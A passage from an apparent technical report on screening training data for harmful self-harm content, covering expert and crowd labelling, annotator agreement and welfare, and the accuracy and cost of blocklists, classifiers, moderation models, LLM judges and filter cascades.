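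The researchers gave an OpenAI model the draft rules, had it sort the collected posts into the five levels, and used the results to choose posts for the experts. Few of the posts were harmful, so having the experts read them all would have wasted their time and exposed them to a lot of distressing text. The experts did not look at the model's labels while they worked.

The final benchmark includes only 33 items from the question-and-answer site, or about 1 in 400 of those collected. This ratio does not estimate how common harmful posts are, because the researchers were choosing a small set for experts to read and included harmless and unrelated items. When an item was an answer, the experts saw the question as context.

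Two medical experts, a clinician and a professor of psychiatry, labelled each item independently and wrote down their reasons. The first version of the rules came from Korea's suicide prevention law and from the documents of a group that monitors harmful posts, and some of its categories were vague or overlapped. The researchers therefore worked in three rounds and revised the rules with the experts after each one:

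- In the first round, the experts labelled 196 text items. The researchers then clarified seven subcategories, added two and removed one.
- In the second, they labelled 175 posts from Twitter, and the researchers merged four subcategories into two.
- In the third, they labelled 95 posts with images, and the researchers completed the rules, which now have 25 subcategories with examples.

The researchers finally dropped 14 items about games, comics and similar subjects that none of the labellers could understand, which left 452.

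After the second round, the two experts' agreement on the five levels was 0.77 (Cohen's kappa). When they disagreed, another psychiatry professor joined them and the three reached a consensus. The kappa shows that trained people can apply these rules fairly consistently, but it is weak evidence about question-and-answer pairs, because four-fifths of the benchmark comes from Twitter. The items from the question-and-answer site all came from the first round, when the rules were roughest, although the researchers checked every label at the end.

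They then tested how well language models could apply the same rules. They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 2024, GPT-4 was given the original Korean text and five examples of each level. Its F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 66.46 out of 100 for picking out illegal items and 77.09 for separating illegal and harmful items from the rest. Its recall in the second task was 89%, which implies a precision of about 68%, so roughly a third of the items it flagged belonged at a lower level. Precision would be much worse on ordinary forum data, where harmful answers are rarer than in this benchmark.

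When the researchers machine-translated the benchmark into English, the two scores fell to 61.53 and 66.33. The translation sometimes garbled slang and abbreviations, which is a good reason to label text in its original language. The 2026 journal version of the study, *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* (Park, Baik and colleagues), reports the same headline scores. Those scores come from a model that developers have long since replaced, so newer models may do better.

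The experiments also show how much detailed rules can help. GPT-3.5 scored 37.63 at separating illegal and harmful items from the rest when given only the names of the levels, and 59.10 when given full descriptions of every level and subcategory. Describing the levels but not the subcategories hardly raised the score, and recall fell from 66% to 58%. General definitions seem to be less useful to a model than a list of the kinds of text that belong at each level.

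Detailed instructions may help people too. Shing and colleagues gave two experts a one-line definition of each risk level and told them to rely on their training. Two others got longer instructions that listed warning signs in a person's thoughts, feelings, plans and circumstances. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 for the first pair and 0.84 for the second. But with only two people in each group, the difference could be due to the people rather than the instructions.

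### What crowd workers can judge

Experts are expensive and hard to find, so many researchers use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In *SAFETEXT*, Levy, Allaway and colleagues (2022) used them to find advice that is physically dangerous but doesn't look dangerous. They started with about 17,000 posts from two satirical Reddit forums that share bad advice, and asked five workers whether each post could lead to physical harm. At least four of the five agreed on 2,147 posts.

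The researchers then asked whether a child would have the common sense not to follow the advice. For 370 posts, or 17% of the physically harmful ones, at least three of five workers thought a child would not. The danger in most of the harmful advice on these forums was therefore obvious. The proportion could be different for sincere advice, because satirists usually want readers to notice the joke. The 370 posts are the most likely to mislead someone, and they contain few words that a blocklist could look for.

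Levy and colleagues rewrote each post as a situation followed by a piece of advice, then had workers write safe advice for the same situations. The final dataset has 367 situations, each with both safe and unsafe advice. This format is close to a question-and-answer pair, and it is a good test of whether a labeller or filter responds to the advice itself or only to the topic.

Two of their choices would be mistakes in screening for self-harm. They told workers not to count text that causes mental harm, because they wanted only advice that would injure someone who followed it. Under that rule, a labeller might pass an answer that deepens a person's hopelessness without telling them to do anything. They also required four votes out of five, which keeps a benchmark clean but discards many harmful texts.

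Suppose each worker recognises a certain kind of harmful answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. A threshold of at least four flags from the five workers will catch such an answer only 53% of the time, while a threshold of at least two will catch it 97% of the time. The lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If each worker wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, about 8% of harmless answers will get at least two flags, compared with 0.05% that get at least four. A developer could use the lower threshold to choose which pairs to send to an expert, who would make the final decision.

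### Comparing experts with crowd workers

The best direct comparison comes from Shing and colleagues, who had four experts and a group of crowd workers rate the same 245 Reddit users. The crowd workers got longer instructions than the experts and had to pass a test on seven clear examples. Their combined rating matched the experts' combined rating for 123 users, was too high for 84 and too low for 38. Of the 44 users the experts rated at severe risk, the crowd workers rated 34 at the same level and only 2 at low or no risk.

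For a service that looks for people in danger, overestimating risk is better than underestimating it, but this may not be true for screening training data. Labellers who react strongly to signs of distress may flag harmless disclosures, and they might not be as cautious about a warm, confident answer that contains dangerous advice. The comparison measured only the writer's risk, so it can't show how well crowd workers judge harm to a reader.

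Experts don't always agree with each other either. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021) uses four psychiatrists' ratings of 500 Reddit users. As a group, the psychiatrists agreed noticeably less than Shing and colleagues' experts did. The table compares the agreement figures from these projects.

| Source | Labellers | What they rated | Agreement |
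|---|---|---|---|
| Shing and colleagues | Four experts in suicide risk | Writer's risk, 245 people | Alpha 0.81 |
| Shing and colleagues | Crowd workers | Writer's risk, 865 people | Alpha 0.55 |
| *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* | Four psychiatrists | Writer's risk, 500 people | Alpha 0.69 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Writer's risk, 20 posts | Weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 |
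| Wang and colleagues | Three psychology graduate students | Mostly writer's risk, 300 chat segments | Fleiss' kappa 0.57, later 0.73 |
| Park and colleagues | Two medical experts | Harm to the reader, Korean posts | Cohen's kappa 0.77 |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the highest comes from only 20 posts and is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Krishnan and colleagues used a version that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so on a four-level scale, confusing two neighbouring levels carries one-ninth of the penalty for confusing the lowest with the highest. The psychiatrists disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts in each comparison, always by one level. In screening, one level can determine whether a pair is kept or deleted, so a developer should also check the unweighted agreement on that decision.

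Practice and better rules can raise agreement. Agreement among the graduate students working with Wang and colleagues rose from 0.57 to 0.73 over three rounds of revising the guidelines, and reached 0.84 to 0.88 in later checks. The researchers settled disputes by majority vote and discarded segments on which the labellers could not reach a consensus. Discarding these segments makes the dataset tidier but removes the hardest cases, which will still appear in the real data a filter has to screen.

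High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because people can share a mistake or a questionable rule. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, one psychiatrist wrote the rating scale, rated all 516 posts and wrote the instructions for the language models. The researchers acknowledge that a model with a higher score is closer to that psychiatrist's judgement, but not necessarily more correct.

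Crowd labels are cheap enough to be worth using where they are good enough to train a classifier. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports that the crowd ratings in Shing and colleagues' dataset cost an average of $0.09 each. At that price, five ratings for each of 10,000 pairs would cost $4,500. There is also some evidence that crowd labels can be good enough. *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017) found that tweets on which several crowd workers agreed were about as useful for training as tweets labelled by experts, though this result does not cover tweets on which the workers disagreed.

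Non-experts may do best with questions of fact. Yates and colleagues asked three laypeople whether the writer of a post was claiming to have a diagnosis of depression, and accepted the claim if at least two said yes. This takes no medical training, but it does take careful reading, because some posts are hypothetical, deny a diagnosis or quote someone else. Screeners could divide their own rules between laypeople and clinicians. A layperson can say whether an answer is about the asker's self-harm and whether it encourages self-harm. A clinician is better placed to say whether health advice is dangerous or whether an unfamiliar drug name matters.

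### Protecting the people who label

Labelling self-harm content can harm the people who do it. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), which tests automated ratings of suicide risk, acknowledges that clinicians had to read distressing material at length to produce its labels. Park and colleagues warn that prolonged exposure can cause severe mental stress even in medical professionals, and they kept their benchmark small for this reason.

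Preselecting pairs with a model reduces how much people have to read. If 1 pair in 1,000 is harmful, a labeller reading pairs at random will go through about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones. If a model preselects pairs and half of its choices are harmful, the labeller needs to read only 200. The labeller still reads 100 harmful answers, but they now make up half of the reading, so each session may be harder even though there are far fewer sessions. Someone also has to read a sample of the pairs the model did not select.

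Park and colleagues also expect moderators to find confirming a model's label less stressful than classifying a post from scratch. That may be true, but a suggested label can influence the person checking it. This is a reason to hide the model's labels from people making a test set, as the researchers did, and to show the labels only in routine moderation.

The psychiatrists who worked with Krishnan and colleagues labelled at their own pace in limited sessions, and could stop at any time without giving a reason. They had no targets or deadlines, and their hospital's usual support for clinicians remained available. The researchers report no adverse effects. But the psychiatrists deal with suicide risk as part of their job, and two of the three labelled only 20 posts.

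Crowd workers have less protection. Payment per item encourages them to keep going, they may have no employer to offer support, and the person who hires them usually doesn't know whether they have a history of self-harm. A clear warning before the task, like the one Wang and colleagues gave their labellers, lets people decline. Paying workers by the hour and letting them skip any item would probably help too, because they could then stop reading something upsetting without losing money.

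The people who wrote the posts also need protection. Park and colleagues replaced names, locations and contact details with tags before labelling. They share their benchmark only with researchers who have ethics approval and agree not to pass it on. Krishnan and colleagues give approved researchers the posts' identification numbers instead of their text, so if someone deletes a post, later users cannot retrieve it.

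## Choosing automated filters

Once people have labelled a sample, the developer has to choose a filter for the rest of the dataset. The main options are blocklists, small classifiers, dedicated moderation models and LLM judges. The options later in this list generally cost more to run and depend less on exact wording.

### Blocklists

To apply a word blocklist, a program splits the text into words and compares them with the list. In C4, a single match removes a page, but a developer could require several. An address blocklist does the same with web addresses, and an entry can cover a whole site, one section of it, or every address that contains a certain word.

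Checking page addresses against a blocklist takes very little computation, so ordinary processors can handle billions of pages. Anyone can read the list, see why a page was removed, and reproduce the result. A blocklist is also the best way to handle a site that exists to promote self-harm, because one entry removes every page, including those that seem harmless out of context. But someone has to find these sites and keep the list up to date, and blocking a general advice forum would remove thousands of good answers along with a few harmful ones.

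Word lists work less well for self-harm than for pornography. Explicit sexual words are fairly rare on pages about other subjects, but prevention pages and supportive replies use much the same vocabulary as harmful answers. Mendu and colleagues warn that a filter may flag a medical article about suicide prevention for containing the term "self-harm". A word list also misses a harmful reply such as "Probably, yes", which contains no listed term. A list of self-harm terms can still be useful for finding candidates if the developer searches the question as well as the answer and sends the matches to a better filter instead of deleting them.

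Many standard corpus filters have no self-harm category. The word list used for C4 and FineWeb covers sexual and hateful language, and URL blocklists often target spam and adult sites. A developer who starts from a "filtered" corpus should check which categories the filter covered.

### Small classifiers

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

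Mendu and colleagues built a web page classifier called HarmFormer. It has 149 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It labels each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of the five categories of harm in their survey. The researchers had already used a GPT-4o prompt to label three million pages, and these labels served as the training labels for HarmFormer. They selected about 258,000 of the pages, leaving out most of the safe ones so that the training data would include enough examples of the rarer labels.

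On toxic pages about self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer's precision and recall were both 0.88. These scores measure agreement with the GPT-4o prompt, whose own precision against human labels was only 0.59 in this category. A classifier that matched the prompt perfectly would also repeat its false alarms.

If 88% of the pages that HarmFormer flags also have the prompt's toxic label, and 59% of those are truly harmful, then about 52% of HarmFormer's flags are correct, plus any harmful pages among the other 12%. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be well above or below it because the 59% is very uncertain.

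The training labels seem to matter more than the classifier's design. HateBERT, which other researchers had trained to detect hate speech, detected only 29% of the toxic pages in HarmFormer's test set across all five categories. After Mendu and colleagues trained it on their own labels, it detected 78%. The model underlying HarmFormer detected 79% when limited to the same 512 tokens, and 81% with its full 1,024. A longer window helps with web pages, but most question-and-answer pairs would fit in 512 tokens.

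A developer with only a few hundred labels could try a linear probe. A probe runs each text through an existing language model and learns a weighted sum of the model's internal values that separates two classes. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on four small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 400 social media posts from one dataset and 600 from another. Half of each sample were self-harm posts.

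They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen self-harm post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control post. Guessing would give 0.5. The best probe for each model had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset and 0.92 to 0.97 on the second. The researchers attribute the difference to figurative language in the first dataset and cleaner labels in the second. On the first dataset, the probes often missed self-harm posts that used metaphors, and they wrongly flagged mental-health campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis.

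The labels in both datasets record whether a post is about self-harm, not whether it could harm a reader. A probe trained on them could find self-harm content for another filter to examine, but it couldn't identify which answers to delete. A classifier needs training labels for harmful answers to do that.

Once trained, a small classifier takes little compute to run. A model of HarmFormer's size does roughly one-fiftieth as much arithmetic per token as a model with 8 billion parameters. The developer can run the classifier on their own hardware and choose its threshold. The main expense is good labels, and the developer has to retrain the classifier if the rules change.

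### Dedicated moderation models

Companies train moderation models to check what users ask chatbots and what chatbots reply. Some, such as OpenAI's moderation service, return a score for each category of harm, while others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, write a short verdict. Many of these models have a self-harm category, and a developer can use them without collecting training labels. Some label the question and the answer separately, which is useful for screening because a pair with a dangerous question and a supportive answer may be worth keeping.

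A moderation model applies the rules it learned in training, which may not suit the dataset. For example, Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, on their 491 hand-labelled pages, splitting each page into 500-character chunks and using the highest score. Across all five categories of harm, Perspective had a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.80, compared with 0.79 and 0.87 for their GPT-4o prompt. They explain that Perspective was trained mainly on hateful, sexual and biased text.

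The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the researchers had refined it to do well on their own labelled pages. But they found a similar gap in recall on a separate set of 1,680 short texts that OpenAI released, where the prompt's recall was 0.91 and Perspective's was 0.55. Perspective was more precise on that set (0.82 against 0.72). None of these figures is for self-harm alone.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) provide separate figures for self-harm. They tested moderation models and general language models on harmful questions and on harmful answers, with 100 examples per category in each set. They ran each test five times and averaged the results. The table shows seven of the 23 filters they tested on answers. The false-positive rates come from 300 harmless answers.

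| Filter | Kind | Harmful self-harm answers detected (95% interval) | Harmful self-harm questions detected | False-positive rate on answers | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 95.2% (89–98) | 66.6% | 0.0% | $0.95 |
| Ministral 3B | LLM judge | 94.4% (88–97) | 96.2% | 6.9% | $0.014 |
| gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 92.4% (85–96) | 93.4% | 0.2% | $0.107 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Moderation model | 91.0% (84–95) | 91.0% | 0.0% | $0.011 |
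| Llama Guard 4 | Moderation model | 89.0% (81–94) | 64.2% | 2.7% | $0.10 |
| OpenAI moderation | Moderation model | 84.0% (76–90) | 87.4% | 0.7% | Free |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Moderation model | 36.0% (27–46) | 36.0% | 0.0% | $0.005 |

For screening, the results on answers matter most, and they can differ a lot from the results on questions. Llama Guard 4 detected 89% of the answers but only 64% of the questions. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on answers but missed a third of the questions, possibly because a question from someone in distress can be ambiguous, while a harmful answer contains the dangerous material itself. All 23 filters together averaged 86.4% on self-harm answers. With only 100 examples, the intervals are too wide to rank the leading filters with confidence, though ShieldGemma is clearly worse.

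Forum data will probably be harder to screen than these examples. Waibl and colleagues included only clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, so the results give little evidence of how the filters handle borderline ones, such as disclosures or recovery stories. A language model wrote all the answers and another paraphrased them, and a chatbot's detailed reply to a dangerous request is easier to recognise as harmful than a cruel two-word reply on a forum. The researchers checked 20 of the 100 self-harm pairs by hand.

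The low false-positive rates also call for caution. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless answers in a test could still wrongly flag up to about 1.3% of harmless answers overall, or 1.3 million in 100 million harmless pairs. The rate could be even higher on a mental-health forum, where many harmless answers discuss self-harm.

The settings of a moderation model can matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". It detects 95.8% of the harmful answers across all categories if the developer treats controversial text as harmful, and 88.8% if not. The table shows results for the stricter setting. That setting caused no false alarms on this benchmark, but none of the answers were borderline. On a real forum, the controversial label might cover many disclosures, much like the middle level in the Korean rules.

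Waibl and colleagues also found a problem with testing filters on machine-written text. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful questions, well ahead of every other filter. A modified Mistral model had written some of those questions. When the researchers had a different model paraphrase them, the Mistral filter's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed. They think the filter had picked up statistical traces of the related model's writing. Developers who write test pairs with a language model should therefore avoid testing a filter from the same family on them, or at least paraphrase the pairs first.

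### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the labelling rules, perhaps a few examples, and the question-and-answer pair to label. It writes a label, sometimes after a short explanation. The developer can change the rules by editing the instructions, and needs human labels only to test the judge. The judge can also use the question to interpret the answer, so it has a better chance than a word list of recognising when an answer such as "Probably, yes" is dangerous.

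But a prompt that works with one model may fail with another. When Mendu and colleagues gave their prompt to other models, its recall (the share of toxic pages found) fell from 79% with GPT-4o to 55% with Gemini 2 Flash, 23% with Gemma 2 27B, and 3% with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. They had expected lower scores because they had written the prompt for GPT-4o.

Longer prompts don't always make a filter more accurate. Waibl and colleagues compared a short prompt with two longer ones on their set of questions. GPT-5.2 labelled 93.9% of the questions correctly with the short prompt, 86.1% with a longer description of the task, and 89.8% when that description also listed the categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer prompts, scoring 84.5% with either one and 74.5% with the short prompt.

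Detailed rules helped GPT-3.5 classify the Korean posts, but that task depended on the exact boundaries between levels. A short question may be enough to separate obviously harmful text from obviously harmless text. Screening forum answers is closer to the Korean task, so detailed rules are a sensible starting point, but the developer should test them on the model that will do the screening.

A judge may also fail to apply the rule it was given. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to judge texts by one criterion at a time: offensive wording, harmful intent, or usable instructions for causing harm. One dataset contains social media posts about sensitive subjects, including drugs, sex and self-harm. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall above 0.9 on its ordinary labels, which combine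 different kinds of unsafe text, but recall fell to 0.20 when they were asked only about usable instructions.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B found 99% of the texts with usable instructions but also wrongly flagged about a fifth of all the texts. All four models tended to be too strict about wording and often flagged mild, joking or quoted language.

The researchers produced the reference labels in this experiment by applying rules to scores from another model, GPT-4.1. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority judgement matched the labels for usable instructions 98% of the time. This makes the labels fairly credible, but few posts in the dataset contain such instructions, so the recall figures may depend on a small number of texts.

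Zhang and colleagues also found that models often confused harmful intent with usable instructions. This matters less for screening, since an answer is harmful if it either encourages self-harm or gives usable help with it. The greater danger is that a judge misses calm, practical instructions because they contain no hostile or emotional language. A test set should therefore include enough of these answers to measure recall on them separately.

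Judges sometimes return no label. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, gave no usable verdict on about 7% of the answers. A company's safety system may also block a request before the model responds, and the researchers counted these blocks as harmful verdicts. A developer needs a plan for unlabelled pairs, because a program that keeps them by default could keep some of the worst answers.

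### Detecting real failures

Filters do much worse on a collection of real chatbot failures. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot's behaviour could have harmed the organisation that ran it, and tested whether moderation tools would have flagged them. They also rewrote each conversation without the bad behaviour to measure false alarms.

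Perspective flagged 10% of the failures and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 12%, and neither flagged any harmless conversations. Microsoft's Azure service flagged 49% of the failures and 3% of the harmless conversations. Llama Guard, combined with a tool that detects attempts to manipulate the chatbot, flagged 43% of the failures and 29% of the harmless conversations. Three general language models, given descriptions of the types of failure, flagged between 75% and 90% of the failures.

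These figures don't show that moderation tools miss most harmful answers about self-harm. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a moderation tool can't detect without knowing the facts, and others involved chatbots that embarrassed a company or lost track of a conversation. The results combine ten categories, and encouraging self-harm is only part of one of them. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

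The language models also had an advantage because their instructions described the categories the researchers had used to classify the incidents. But a developer screening for self-harm can give a language-model judge the same advantage by including the project's labelling rules in its instructions. Le Jeune and colleagues think most of the moderation tools did poorly partly because they couldn't follow a problem across several messages. A question-and-answer pair is much shorter than most conversations, but a filter that reads only the answer has the same weakness.

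### Combining filters in a cascade

Screening 100 million answers would cost about $95,000 with GPT-5.2, at the price in the table, and about $1,100 with Qwen3Guard. The same prices per item give estimates of about $9.2 million and $107,000 for the 9.7 billion web documents behind Olmo 3, but the true costs would be higher because web pages are usually longer than these answers. Detailed rules also add to the cost, because the GPT-5.2 price assumes a very short prompt. If the rules take up 2,000 tokens and each pair only 200, the model has to process about ten times as much text, although companies often charge less for repeated instructions.

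A cascade reduces computation by using a lightweight filter to select the pairs that a more compute-intensive filter will examine. Suppose 100,000 of 100 million pairs contain harmful answers. A small classifier with a low threshold sends 95% of the harmful pairs and 5% of the harmless ones to an LLM judge, which flags 90% of the harmful pairs it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs |
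|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Passed on by the classifier | 95,000 | 4,995,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 85,500 | 49,950 |

In the cascade, the judge examines about 5.1 million pairs instead of 100 million, which reduces its cost from $95,000 to about $4,800. The cascade also raises precision, from 8% to 63%, because it flags a harmless pair only if both filters misclassify it. If the judge screened the whole dataset with the same error rates, it would flag 90,000 harmful pairs and 999,000 harmless ones.

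This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the judge is at least as accurate on the pairs it receives as on average pairs. A self-harm classifier will mostly forward disclosures, prevention messages and supportive replies, which are the harmless texts a judge is most likely to flag by mistake. If the judge flags 10% of them instead of 1%, precision falls from 63% to 15%.

Recall cannot rise from one stage to the next. The classifier in this example misses 5,000 harmful pairs, which never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge could not catch them. The first filter should therefore have a low threshold, and developers should evaluate it mainly by its recall. Using filters that make different mistakes also helps. A word list and a classifier trained on posts selected by that list will probably miss the same indirect wording, so it may be safer to send a pair to the next stage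 if either a word list or an independently trained classifier flags it.

Mendu and colleagues used a cascade to find pages for their test set. GPT-4o, given a broad prompt, narrowed a million pages to about 50,000, and two experts then labelled a small selection by hand. This saved the experts' time, but GPT-4o still had to process every page. HarmFormer is a small classifier trained on a sample that GPT-4o labelled once, and it can then screen the whole corpus. This is usually cheaper for a very large corpus, but the classifier learns GPT-4o's mistakes, and no better filter checks its decisions unless the developer adds one.

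For a small dataset, a cascade is often unnecessary. GPT-5.2 could screen 100,000 fine-tuning pairs for about $95 with a short prompt, or up to about $1,000 with detailed rules. Each harmful answer also makes up a larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining set, so it makes sense to check every fine-tuning pair with the best available judge and reserve cascades for pretraining data.

### What developers do in practice

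In *Researchy Questions*, Rosset, Chung and colleagues (2024) describe how they filtered more than a billion search queries to build a dataset of difficult questions. They first used simple rules and existing classifiers to reduce the queries to 15.7 million. GPT-3 then labelled 200,000 of these, and a small classifier trained on its labels reduced the set to a million questions that needed more than a short factual answer. A second classifier, trained on labels from ChatGPT, kept 146,000 questions that needed to be broken into several smaller ones, and removing near-duplicates left 102,000.

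The researchers then used GPT-4, their most expensive model, to score every remaining question on eight attributes. They removed about 2%, or roughly 2,000 questions, because they thought trying to answer them would carry too high a risk of harm. Using GPT-4 on all 15.7 million queries would have meant scoring about 150 times as many.

Earlier filters had already removed adult and medical queries, and the medical filter probably removed many questions about self-harm. The 2% therefore doesn't measure how common harmful text is in search queries. The earlier stages also selected questions by type, not by harm, so the cascade wasn't designed to find dangerous text. GPT-4 screened questions, so a similar process for question-and-answer pairs would also need to check the answers.

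Some developers still use only broad filters for pretraining data. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (November 2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, and left detection tailored to individual harms to future work. The "not safe for work" filter may catch some graphic descriptions of self-harm, but a politely worded harmful answer could pass all three filters.

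Reflection screened its fine-tuning data more closely. To create safety examples, it prompted a model with the company's safety policy and had it write several answers to each request. An LLM judge then discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The check for refusals is also relevant to self-harm, because a filter that only looks for dangerous help would keep an answer that turns away someone asking for support.

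## What the filters overlook

A filter's recall doesn't show why it misses some harmful answers, and the remedy depends on the reason. A longer word list won't catch dangerous advice written in ordinary words, and if the filter is given only the answer, using a larger model won't supply the missing question. Much of the research on missed content is about people in distress rather than answers that could harm a reader, so it shows which kinds of language are hard to interpret but not how many harmful answers a filter lets through.

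### Indirect wording

Someone can encourage a stranger to die by telling the stranger that they have earned a rest. Such an answer contains nothing that a word list would match, and a classifier trained mostly on explicit examples may give it a low score.

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,003 messages to test how AI systems respond to indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm and distress. About nine in ten came from online communities in Singapore, and the rest from five public datasets. The researchers used text patterns and classifiers to find posts, but deliberately kept uncertain cases and posts with no explicit self-harm keyword. They removed personal details from nearly 4,000 forum posts and otherwise left the wording unchanged. Three language models rewrote the others as chat messages, search queries or answers to an intake form.

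Rewriting can change how serious a message sounds. Two of the researchers compared 270 rewrites with the originals and estimated that about 10% exaggerated or played down the risk, even after automated quality checks.

Three clinicians and three peer-support practitioners independently labelled the same 30 messages for what the writer was going through, why the writer might be saying it, and how an AI system should respond. The researchers measured the overlap between two people by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number that either had used. It averaged 0.55 for the clinicians and 0.51 for the peer supporters. Both groups largely agreed on which messages expressed a wish to die, but the clinicians often disagreed about which ones expressed emotional distress.

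The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash imitate each of the six practitioners and label the remaining messages. The share labeled as benign everyday language was 55% for one imitation and only 27% for another. Thirty examples are not much to base an imitation on, but the gap suggests that a filter's measured recall on indirect language could depend heavily on who labeled the messages.

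Five models replied to 2,001 of the messages, and three other models judged the replies. A reply counted as fully aligned with a profile if it was appropriate and did everything the profile required, such as offering support and asking a follow-up question.

| Model | Full alignment, lowest to highest of six profiles | Asked a follow-up question when peer-support profiles wanted one | Asked one when clinician profiles wanted one |
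|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 37.0–90.5% | 74.4% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.2–88.5% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9–83.7% | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.6–80.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.5–78.6% | 73.6% | 63.5% |

Tan and colleagues didn't count missed cases, because they graded replies and never asked the models to detect self-harm. Under the clinician profile that produced the lowest scores, 11% to 13% of replies failed, and another 51% to 60% were appropriate but incomplete. The follow-up questions are probably the nearest thing to a measure of recognition. When a profile called for support, the models offered it 90.5% to 99.9% of the time, but a sympathetic reply doesn't show that a model noticed a veiled reference to suicide, since the same reply would suit someone who had had a bad day at work.

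VEILED-SH measures how models respond to a writer who may be at risk, so it offers only indirect evidence about harmful answers. It suggests that a filter will have trouble when both the question and the answer are worded indirectly, since trained people disagree even about the question alone.

Figures of speech can also lower a filter's scores. In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum by the severity of the suicidal thoughts or behaviour they expressed. At the same severity, Microsoft's Azure moderation service tended to score figurative memes lower than literal ones. The best-performing language model also underestimated severity more often for figurative memes, even when it had correctly identified the figure of speech. An LLM judge told to look for metaphors may therefore still underestimate severity.

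More specific instructions may help. Krishnan and colleagues wrote a prompt that defined each level of suicide risk by clinical signs, such as whether the writer had a plan. With this prompt, the model's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, was 0.562, compared with 0.395 for the best moderation service. Asking the model to reason first lowered its score on long Reddit posts but raised it on short statements written by clinicians. These results also concern the writer's risk, but they are a reason to test a judge both with and without reasoning.

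One way to check a filter is to take harmful answers it already catches, mask the explicit self-harm words and score them again. If the scores drop sharply, the filter depends on those words. When Wang and colleagues masked such words in SuiChat-CN, their collection of Chinese group chats, GPT-5's F1 score fell only from 72.0 to 70.1, and GLM-5.1's rose from 71.1 to 75.1. Those models still had the surrounding messages, so masking would probably hurt a classifier more if it received only one short answer.

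A developer can search the unflagged data by meaning to find indirect answers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues used this method in *Triaging Casual From Critical* (2026) to find indirect references to self-harm in young people's private messages. A developer could use known harmful answers as search terms and have people read the closest unflagged matches.

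### Community slang

Members of self-harm communities often replace plain terms with their own innocent-looking words. A general filter's training data contains few examples of the words used in this sense, and adding them to a blocklist would remove a lot of unrelated text, because many are everyday words.

Sukhija, Mancinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, studied this slang in two Reddit forums about self-injury. They couldn't decode some of it until they found a post that explained the most popular terms, which gave them a list of 16. They counted these terms in the latest 1,000 posts in each forum and chose the five most common. They then downloaded 480 threads that contained at least one of the five, all from a three-month period. They removed 70 threads that had only a title or used the term literally, which left 410.

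Three people sorted the threads by main topic. The largest groups were about belonging to the community (103 threads), medical care (102), sarcasm and self-deprecation (67), and curiosity about self-harm (54). Another 25 were about hiding or managing scars, and 25 treated self-harm as a source of self-worth. The forum with stricter moderation had 80 of the 102 threads on medical care, while the more permissive one had 59 of the 67 in the sarcasm and self-deprecation group.

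The slang is therefore good for finding threads about self-harm but poor for telling which of them are harmful. A matching thread might contain a plea for company, sound advice on treating a wound, or tips for hiding self-harm from family. Tone doesn't separate these either. The strictly moderated forum scored as more negative than the permissive one on a word-based sentiment measure, perhaps because joking makes a thread score as more positive.

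Sukhija and colleagues labelled topics, so their study doesn't measure the writer's risk or harm to a reader. They also chose every thread because it contained slang, so the study can't show how much self-harm content uses slang.

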